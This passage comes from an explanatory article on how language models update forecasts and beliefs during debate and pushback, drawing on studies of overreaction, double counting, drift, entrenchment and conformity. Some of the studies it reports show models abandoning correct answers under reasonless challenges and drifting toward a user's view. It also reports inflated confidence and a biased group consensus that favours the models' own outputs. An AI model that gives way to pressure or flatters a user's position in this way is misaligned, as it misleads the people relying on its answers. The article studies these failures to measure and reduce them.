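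| Model | Ratio, opposing advice | Ratio, supporting advice | Switched, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.095 | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | Not measured | Not measured | 81.8% | 36.2% |

The models responded to supporting advice almost correctly but moved much too far after opposing advice. An ideal forecaster would switch answers only if its confidence were below the adviser's accuracy. With an adviser that was right 70% of the time, Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time when its confidence was below about 0.96. Even with an adviser that was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, the model switched more than half the time when its confidence was below 0.77. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong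 Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people also tend to give weak evidence too much weight, though they give strong evidence too little.

If k were 2.58, the model in the opening example would fall from 0.75 to 0.27 instead of 0.5625, and its squared error would be about 2.5 times what it would be if it ignored the opponent. This is not an estimate of the harm in the experiment, because Kumaran and colleagues calculated the ratio question by question, and such ratios can be very large when the justified revision is tiny. The ratio also can't be 2.58 for every question, because an adviser with 90% accuracy justifies a fall from 0.75 to 0.25, and a fall 2.58 times as large would end below zero.

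#### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

Gemma 3 12B switched answers much less often when it was shown its first answer, but it still overreacted to opposing advice. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence by about 0.21 without any new information. When Kumaran and colleagues subtracted this increase, opposing advice still moved the model's confidence 2.0 times as far as a Bayesian update would have.

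The two errors partly cancel. With the answer shown and opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B ended up 0.086 too confident in its first answer on average, and Gemma 3 27B was almost exactly right. For GPT-4o, the overreaction was stronger than the boost, and its final confidence was 0.25 too low. We therefore can't tell from how often a model changes its mind whether it weighs objections correctly.

The boost depended on the answer being presented as the model's own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, Gemma switched about equally often whether the answer was shown (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

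A debate is closer to the condition in which the model saw its earlier answer, since debating models usually see their earlier statements. But a debating model also sees its own reasoning, which could strengthen the boost, and its opponent's reasoning, which could deserve more or less weight than a bare answer. In the experiment, the adviser answered only once and gave no argument. The models were given a stated accuracy for the adviser and told that it had trained on the same data. If the shared data implied shared errors, the justified revisions were smaller than the researchers assumed, and the models overshot by more.

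### Counting the same objection twice

A model can also overshoot by making a series of revisions that each look reasonable. Suppose the opponent in the opening example repeats its objection in two more rounds, and the model treats each repetition as an independent objection from a source that is right 70% of the time.

| Times the model has heard the objection | Its probability | Justified posterior |
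|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

The model applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step, but to the wrong assumption. After one repetition, it is already slightly further from the justified posterior than if it had ignored the opponent. After two, it has moved three times the justified distance.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether current models make this mistake. Each of their 2,976 main test cases had a hidden yes-or-no fact and six reports about it, three from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how much reports from the same source shared errors, from fully independent to fully redundant, and gave the models all the numbers needed to calculate the exact posterior.

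Three matching reports from one source should count as three if they are independent and as one if they are redundant. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three redundant reports as 2.9, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. From a starting point of 50%, one report justifies 65%, while a weight of 2.9 leads to 86%. Double counting explains only part of this excess, because Gemma's weight is higher than even three independent reports would justify, and Haiku also overweighted independent reports, counting three as 3.9.

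When given the exact degree of dependence, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but one or two cases. In a separate test, they treated a paraphrase of an earlier report almost the same as a word-for-word copy. When Shao and colleagues described the degree of dependence only in words, the two models came within 0.001 in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases, respectively. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the exact answer depended on numbers the models didn't have. The verbal description is still the more realistic condition, since nobody tells a debating model how much of a second rebuttal is new.

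Telling Haiku to count each source only once, an obvious remedy, lowered its expected Brier penalty from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were redundant but raised it from 0.014 to 0.043 when they were independent. For Opus and Sol, whose answers were already almost exact, the same instruction added 0.044 to the penalty when the reports were independent. Telling a model to disregard repeated objections could similarly make it dismiss a second rebuttal that contains new evidence.

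Repeating a claim without arguing for it can also make a model overshoot, though this seems to depend on the model. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had models act as social media users and showed them the same claim in five consecutive news feeds. Gemma 3 4B then rated the claim as truer than claims it had not seen. Qwen2.5-7B gave repeated claims higher ratings on every scale, including how interesting they were, so the effect was not specific to truth. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change.

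### Pushback without reasons

If a user would ask "Are you sure?" regardless of the answer, the question is not evidence that the answer is wrong and justifies no revision. It may still help by prompting the model to work through the problem again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) replied to models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much the models could write before answering again. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 MMLU questions.

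| Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The improvement probably came from the chance to reason in writing rather than from the challenge. The model had to choose its first answer without any written reasoning and could work the problem out only in the longer reply. A condition that allowed the same reasoning without the challenge would show what the challenge added. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence.

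Tran (2026, *Not One Belief*) asked for short answers and found that empty challenges corrected very little. On trivia questions, 81 of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers survived one request to answer again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, while stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Suggesting a plausible wrong answer also turned many right answers into wrong ones. Saying "I think that's wrong" without an alternative unsettled right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones. Part of a rebuttal's influence in a debate may therefore come from the answer it names, regardless of the reasons it gives.

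Tran also found that different measures of confidence can move in opposite directions. As the conversation went on, Qwen2.5-7B stated lower confidence even when its accuracy did not change, while the probability it assigned to the wording of its answer often rose. The results of Kumaran and colleagues, who measured token probabilities, may therefore not apply to debates in which models state their confidence in words.

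Rewording an objection can make a model seem to change its mind when it has not. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) covers eight models and uses five versions of each kind of pushback. Models appeared to abandon their answers 0.9% of the time with one version and 25% to 30% of the time with three others. Those three left out an explicit request to reconsider, and models often responded to the framing instead of the question. For instance, when told that their friends disagreed, they replied that they had no friends. Replies to the framing made up 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model.

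### Detecting overshoot from the forecasts alone

For most real arguments, nobody can calculate the justified posterior. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test that doesn't need it. The paper defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so forecasters who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain.

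The proof is short. If a forecast goes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

A Bayesian's forecasts are a martingale, so the expected value of p′ is p and the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. Its sum over any number of steps also has an expected value of zero.

A forecast that runs 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 has a movement of 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, while its uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, a reduction of 0.04. The movement is three times the reduction in uncertainty, but this could easily happen to a perfect Bayesian who received conflicting evidence, because the two are equal only on average.

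In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, someone watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both will be heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

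Only an extreme path could count as evidence on its own. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin proved that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. Exceeding that would take 68 moves between 0.5 and 0.7.

Averaging over many questions makes the test much more powerful, because conflicting evidence on some questions is balanced by steady progress on others. In the opening example, the model's prediction of 0.75 implies a 0.60 probability that the opponent will agree. The model should move to 0.875 if the opponent agrees and to 0.5625 if it disagrees, so the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.023. If the model responds correctly to agreement but falls to 0.375 after disagreement, the expected movement is 0.066 and the expected fall in uncertainty is 0.028. Over enough questions, the gap between movement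 and the fall in uncertainty would reveal the overreaction, even to someone who didn't know how accurate the opponent was.

The sample has to include the questions on which the opponent agreed. If it includes only disputes, even an ideal forecaster appears to overshoot, because the fall from 0.75 to 0.5625 increases uncertainty. Designs that end the exchange as soon as the models agree have this problem, unless the experimenter also records what the models would have forecast after agreeing.

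Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the averaged test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 300 revisions of 10 percentage points each. Random variation also inflates the result. If each stated probability includes independent noise with standard deviation s, every revision adds 2s² to the apparent excess. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports variation of roughly 10 points between repeated attempts for some models. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 points would add 0.02 per revision, almost as much as the ideal forecaster's entire expected movement in the example. Averaging several forecasts at each stage would reduce the noise.

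The test cannot detect some errors. A revision from exactly 0.5 always contributes zero, no matter how unjustified it is. A model that never changes its prediction, whatever the evidence, also passes, because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. In a sports betting market, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty after the researchers removed very short-term changes.

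### A rule that limits revisions

Overshoot can also be limited by blocking a forecast, before it counts, if it goes further than the forecaster's own view of the arguments allows. Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022) proposed a procedure for this in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*. A debate starts with a proposed forecast, P. Participants add arguments for raising or lowering P, and further arguments for and against those, which each forecaster then rates from 0 to 1.

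From these ratings, a program gives each argument for raising or lowering P a strength. It then calculates C, the average strength of the arguments for raising P minus the average strength of those for lowering it. The forecaster's new probability, F, has to be above P if C is positive and below P if C is negative, and the change must satisfy

|F − P| / P ≤ |C|.

If P is 75% and C is −0.5, the forecaster can lower the forecast as far as 37.5%. If nobody has given a reason to raise or lower the forecast, C is zero and the forecast can't change.

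The rule would stop a model from giving in to pushback that offers no reasons, but C is not a Bayesian measure of evidence. Because the limit is relative to P, a forecast of 5% can't rise above 10% in one debate, even if someone presents a fact that justifies 50%. The rule also only partly protects against repetition. C uses averages, so repeating the only argument for lowering a forecast has no effect. But if an argument for lowering it has one supporting argument rated 0.5, its strength is 0.75, and entering that supporting argument twice raises the strength to 0.875.

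Irwin and colleagues tested the rule by simulating four past debates among human forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open. Software inferred the ratings from users' comments and assigned 0.5 to any argument a user had not mentioned. The rule blocked 82% of the 698 forecasts, most often because they moved too far, and the simulation replaced each blocked forecast with the nearest permitted one. Accuracy improved in three debates and worsened in one. The reported average Brier score fell from 0.217 to 0.204, but the scores listed for the four debates average 0.214, which would make the gain much smaller.

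Even that gain may have little to do with the arguments. The proposed forecast in each simulated debate was the average of the participants' forecasts, so blocking large departures from it pulled individuals toward the group average. That tends to improve their scores regardless of the arguments. Pulling the forecasts toward the average by the same amount, without looking at the arguments, would show whether the rule adds anything.

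## Drift: movement that evidence does not explain

Drift is movement that no new information explains, and it can take several forms. Suppose a model's first forecast is 0.60 and the other models' median forecast is 0.40. If the model's forecast rises to 0.70 over further rounds with no new facts, the model has become more confident in its initial view, which is entrenchment. If its forecast instead falls to 0.45, it has moved toward the group's view, which is conformity.

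In a third pattern, the model becomes more confident in whatever view it currently holds. If the model had already dropped to 0.45 and then continued to 0.30, it would have moved away from its starting view and past the group's while becoming more confident in "no". A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 could be either entrenchment or rising confidence, so experimenters need many questions to tell the two apart.

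### How far beliefs move without an opponent

A claim that debate causes drift, like a claim about accuracy, needs a control without an opponent. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest example in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, showing it only its own earlier answers. At each step they calculated the exact probability the model gave each option.

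Averaged over many runs, the probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. If the model's beliefs formed a martingale, the average would not have shifted. When Kim and colleagues began the list with five answers that the model had given to an ordinary prompt, most of the shift disappeared, so the unusual request for a list of answers may have caused some of it. Most debates last two or three rounds and may end before this kind of movement does. However, a round of debate is very different from a one-letter answer.

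Hao and colleagues measured how often copies of GPT-4o changed their answers with and without input from other copies. On questions where five copies had disagreed, copies that reconsidered alone changed 37.0% of their answers. They changed 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Most of the changes made during debate could therefore have happened without it. For a stricter measure of peer influence, Hao and colleagues looked only at answers that copies had kept when reconsidering alone. Copies that saw their peers' answers switched to one of them in 29.3% of these cases.

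The control has to use the same model and nearly the same prompt. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when asked explicitly to reconsider. On the questions with disagreement, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. For probabilities, the experimenter can subtract the control's average movement from the debate's. If forecasts rise by 0.08 in a debate and by 0.05 without an opponent, the exchange accounts for 0.03 of the rise.

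#### Reading without opposition

A model's context also fills up when it reads or does research. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after four activities. In debate and persuasion, another model tried to change their positions. In the other two, they read long political texts or researched political figures and their writings on the web. The table shows how often stated positions shifted for the four models that did all four activities.

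| Positions that shifted (%) | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |

Opposition probably explains only part of the difference. The debates were about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, often ones on which the two models disagreed, while the reading and research conditions used political survey questions.

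Positions generally shifted toward the politics of the text, but this doesn't prove drift, because the shift could be a response to the text's arguments. To test this, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each survey question. Grok 4 shifted on 90% of a small set of questions after reading conservative texts, and on 83% to 90% when 10 to 200 relevant sentences were hidden. This suggests that the general tone of a text can move a model's position without any argument on the specific question. A condition with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the movement comes from tone and how much from asking again after a long interval.

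### Entrenchment and the Martingale Score

Ideal forecasters can't predict which way their own next revision will go. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a test for entrenchment. They collected a model's belief b before and after each step of reasoning, across many questions, and fitted the line

change in b = β₀ + β₁b.

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. With a score of 0.05, the gap between a belief of 0.80 and a belief of 0.40 grows, on average, from 0.40 to 0.42 in one step. If this continued for ten steps, the gap would reach 0.65. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move toward one another.

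The tests used forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. They covered six models, all now out of date, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model worked under three prompts, making 18 settings per task: one prompt gave no special instruction, one encouraged critical thinking, and one forbade any mention of the opposing view. In each setting, the model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself assigned to the opposite side.

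| Task | Method | Average score | Range | Positive and significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Step by step | 0.037 | 0.002 to 0.090 | 15 of 18 |
| Forecasting | Debate | −0.010 | −0.093 to 0.056 | 0 of 18 |
| Opinions | Step by step | 0.102 | 0.050 to 0.146 | 18 of 18 |
| Opinions | Debate | 0.072 | −0.062 to 0.161 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper decisions | Step by step | 0.057 | −0.149 to 0.103 | 15 of 18 |
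| Paper decisions | Debate | 0.143 | 0.030 to 0.252 | 11 of 18 |

On forecasting questions, step-by-step reasoning had a positive score in every setting, while debate scores were positive in some settings and negative in others, and none was significant. But the debate scores were much less precise. DeepSeek V3's debate score of −0.093 was not significant, even though it was farther from zero than DeepSeek R1's significant score of 0.012 in step-by-step reasoning. The debates could therefore have contained as much entrenchment as the step-by-step reasoning without the test detecting it.

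He and colleagues analyze all three tasks together and conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The results for paper decisions do not fit this conclusion, because debate had a higher entrenchment score than step-by-step reasoning in 13 of the 18 settings. The highest score, 0.252, came from Llama 4 Maverick under the prompt that encouraged critical thinking.

#### Does a high score mean worse forecasts?

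He and colleagues found that settings with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasting, their fitted line gives a Brier score slightly better than 0.25 when the Martingale Score is 0, and worse than 0.25 when it is 0.04. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so these forecasts were poor even without measurable entrenchment. The association held after they adjusted for differences such as the model and the prompt, but they did not establish it for paper decisions, where debate had its highest Martingale Scores.

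The comparison used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so scores of −0.05 and 0.05 counted the same. The comparison therefore links accuracy to predictable revisions in general, not specifically to entrenchment.

Predictable revisions can also improve accuracy. Suppose a model's initial 60% forecasts come true 80% of the time, and its initial 40% forecasts come true 20% of the time. If further reasoning moves the forecasts to 80% and 20%, the Martingale Score is 2, which looks like extreme entrenchment. But the average Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16 because the initial forecasts were underconfident.

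The score misses other kinds of drift. If every forecast rises by 5 percentage points per round, β₀ is 0.05 but the slope, β₁, is zero. A positive slope also doesn't guarantee that each belief moves toward the side it already favors. With β₁ = 0.05 and β₀ = −0.05, a forecast of 0.90 falls slightly and a forecast of 0.20 falls more. Reporting β₀ along with the slope would reveal both cases.

#### Whose belief does the score measure?

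In this experiment, GPT-4o read the reasoning or debate and wrote down a probability after each step. The models being tested did not state probabilities themselves. GPT-4o was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so in the debates the score measures how the arguments changed GPT-4o's estimate. That estimate could move even if neither debater's view did, and it could also miss a real change in a debater's view.

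GPT-4o's probabilities had a correlation of 0.78 with DeepSeek V3's, and of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each judged 20 or fewer problems. These correlations measure agreement on levels of belief, and readers who agree on levels can still disagree about the small changes that determine the slope. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, so later arguments could have influenced the probabilities it gave for earlier ones.

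#### Noise can hide entrenchment

Random error in the earlier belief pushes the score downward. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like a correction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, calculated the size of this effect. For an ideal forecaster, whose true slope is zero, the measured slope tends toward

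−σ² / (V + σ²),

where V is the variance of the true beliefs across questions and σ² is the variance of the error in each reading.

Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and each reading has an independent error of 5 points. An ideal forecaster would then score about −0.038. A model with a true slope of 0.04 would score exactly zero, so its entrenchment would go undetected. Scores near zero in the forecasting debates are therefore weak evidence of sound updating. Independent noise also cannot explain the positive scores for step-by-step reasoning, because it lowers scores. This bias would be smaller if GPT-4o made the same error at every step of a question, since a constant error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next.

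Akke and colleagues removed the bias by bringing in the belief from one step earlier. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are three consecutive readings, their corrected score is

Cov(b₃ − b₂, b₁) / Cov(b₂, b₁).

The error in b₁ is unrelated to the errors in the other two readings, so it no longer creates a false slope. In simulations of an ideal forecaster with noisy readings, the original method gave a slope of −0.035 and the corrected one gave 0.002. The correction needs three readings, but in an experiment with a single revision, researchers could get them by asking for the first forecast twice.

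The corrected test gave a different result for models that received new data. Akke and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments in chemistry and protein design, and gave them the results after each batch. The scores stayed negative after the correction, which means the models overreacted to the data. Their beliefs also moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. So models may become entrenched when they reason without new information and overreact when they receive it. A rebuttal could produce either error, depending on whether the model treats it as new information or as something to argue against.

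The order of the evidence may matter too. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes larger models that gave too little weight to weak evidence if it came late and contradicted an earlier, stronger signal. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' revisions became smaller and followed Bayes' rule less closely as a game went on. In a long debate, a model could therefore appear to have converged because it had become less responsive to evidence, even if its opponent was still supplying new facts.

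### Rising confidence in debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked debating models how likely they were to win. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, took part in 60 debates on six policy motions. In each debate, both sides gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. It made the first estimate before reading anything from its opponent.

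Prasad and Nguyen then ran three more sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself.

| Average stated chance of winning (%) | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, told the odds were even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Copies, estimates made public | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

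An argument that rightly raises one debater's chance of winning must lower the other's by the same amount, so the average over both sides should be 50% after every speech. The rise in that average is therefore drift, which can be established without knowing who won. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished above 75%.

The loss of accuracy also has a minimum that doesn't depend on who won. Under the Brier score's squared-error formula, an average prediction of 72.9% when 50% is correct worsens the expected score by at least 0.053. For an average of 83.3%, the minimum is 0.111.

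Telling the models that the odds were even corrected their first estimates but did not stop their confidence from rising. Most of that rise, from 50.0% to 55.8%, came between the opening and the rebuttal, and the later increase could be due to chance. Asking models to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise more, to about 3 points (from 67.0% to 70.1%), but confidence was still well above 50%.

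These are probabilities of winning a debate, not of a claim being true. A model can give a high probability of winning and a low probability that its assigned position is correct, and policy motions have no outcome to score a forecast against. Prasad and Nguyen also couldn't reliably check individual estimates against the debate results, because their language-model judges often disagreed with one another and sometimes reversed their own verdicts on the same debate.

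Confidence in an answer can also move the other way when a model is challenged, as Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence did under Tran's repeated challenges. In a debate about a future event, an experimenter could ask each side for its chance of winning and the probability of the event. If only the stated chance of winning rose, the debate would be raising the models' estimates of their own performance without making their forecasts overconfident.

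### How a slight bias becomes a consensus

In a group, each model's conformity can amplify a preference that was barely noticeable in any one of them. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with equations that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbors. For a choice between two answers, let m be the group's average position, from −1 if all the models choose the first answer to +1 if they all choose the second. In the next round, the average becomes approximately

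tanh[(λzm + h)/T].

Here h is each model's own bias, λ is how strongly it conforms, z is the number of other models whose answers it reads, and T is the sampling temperature, or randomness. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. In this example, h = 0.1, λz = 2, and each model's first answer depends only on its bias.

| Share choosing the favored answer | First answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
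|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 55% | 65% | 80% | 93% | 98% |
| T = 4 | 51% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

At the lower temperature, a 55–45 preference becomes nearly unanimous within a few rounds, even though no agent has offered evidence. Each round amplifies a small majority when λz/T is above about 1, and randomness breaks the majority up when it is below that. The transition between the two is gradual in small groups. In Choi and colleagues' urn model, by contrast, the group's average belief stays the same however long the agents talk.

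Okawa tested the equations on eleven models with tasks that have no right answer, such as choosing between the symbols "O" and "I" or deciding whether Jane or John should get a management role. The models saw one another's choices without reasons, so a systematic move toward one answer could not reflect evidence. Groups usually reached a biased consensus at low temperatures, even when Okawa gave the individual models only a weak bias. The same happened when models recommended investments (they favored US stocks) and when copies of GPT-3.5 compared chatbot responses (they favored GPT-3.5's own). Performance on both of these tasks was worse at low temperatures.

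Low temperature can also produce unanimity without conformity. In the equation, a model that sees no other answers has an average position of tanh(h/T). With h = 0.1 and T = 0.05, it chooses its favored answer 98% of the time, so a group of identical models would agree from the start. Growth in agreement from round to round is therefore better evidence of conformity than the final consensus.

#### Mixed groups

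The equations predict a weaker consensus when models differ in bias and conformity. Okawa compared groups of three identical models with groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. As the imposed bias varied, the average position ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the same-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed groups. In the most lopsided case, about 85% of the answers in same-model groups were the same, compared with 75% in mixed groups. Equations fitted only to the same-model groups closely predicted the mixed groups' behavior.

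Combining models therefore reduced the bias without removing it. It could less easily reduce a bias that all the models share, such as the tendency to give "yes" too high a probability. Okawa also mixed copies of one model running at different temperatures, which reduced bias and improved performance on the investment and comparison tasks.

A single user can influence a model in a similar way to a group. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a language model played users with different views in five-turn conversations about disputed topics. In 26.6% of 289 conversations, the model under test was neutral or refused to take a position at first, but ended up agreeing with the claim under discussion. Shifts from neutral to disagreement were nearly as common, and models typically drifted toward the user's side.

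### Using agreement as a measure of confidence

If conformity produces some of the agreement in a group, the share of votes for an answer will overstate the chance that it is right. Stan and Napoletano (2026) measured this overstatement in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*. In 4,500 trials, three small models discussed whether claims were true. A unanimous vote implies 100% confidence, but unanimous groups were wrong 18% of the time.

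Stan and Napoletano summarized such errors with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, with each group counting in proportion to its number of answers. For a simple majority vote, the error was 0.160, or 16 percentage points. It fell to 0.016 when they weighted each model's proposals, challenges and concessions by its past reliability, which they could estimate from about 25 questions with known answers.

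Rescaling the majority vote's confidence achieves most of that improvement, without a better way of combining the models. When Stan and Napoletano did this using questions with known answers, the vote's calibration error fell to 0.006. For example, if unanimous groups have been right 82% of the time, a unanimous vote is given 82% confidence instead of 100%.

Rescaling confidence cannot correct a wrong answer. In another condition, two of the three models argued for wrong answers on every question, and the majority vote was right only 37% of the time, both before and after rescaling. The correction also depends on the models behaving as they did on the questions used to estimate it. If a reliable model later began arguing for wrong answers, the system would keep relying on it until someone estimated its reliability again.
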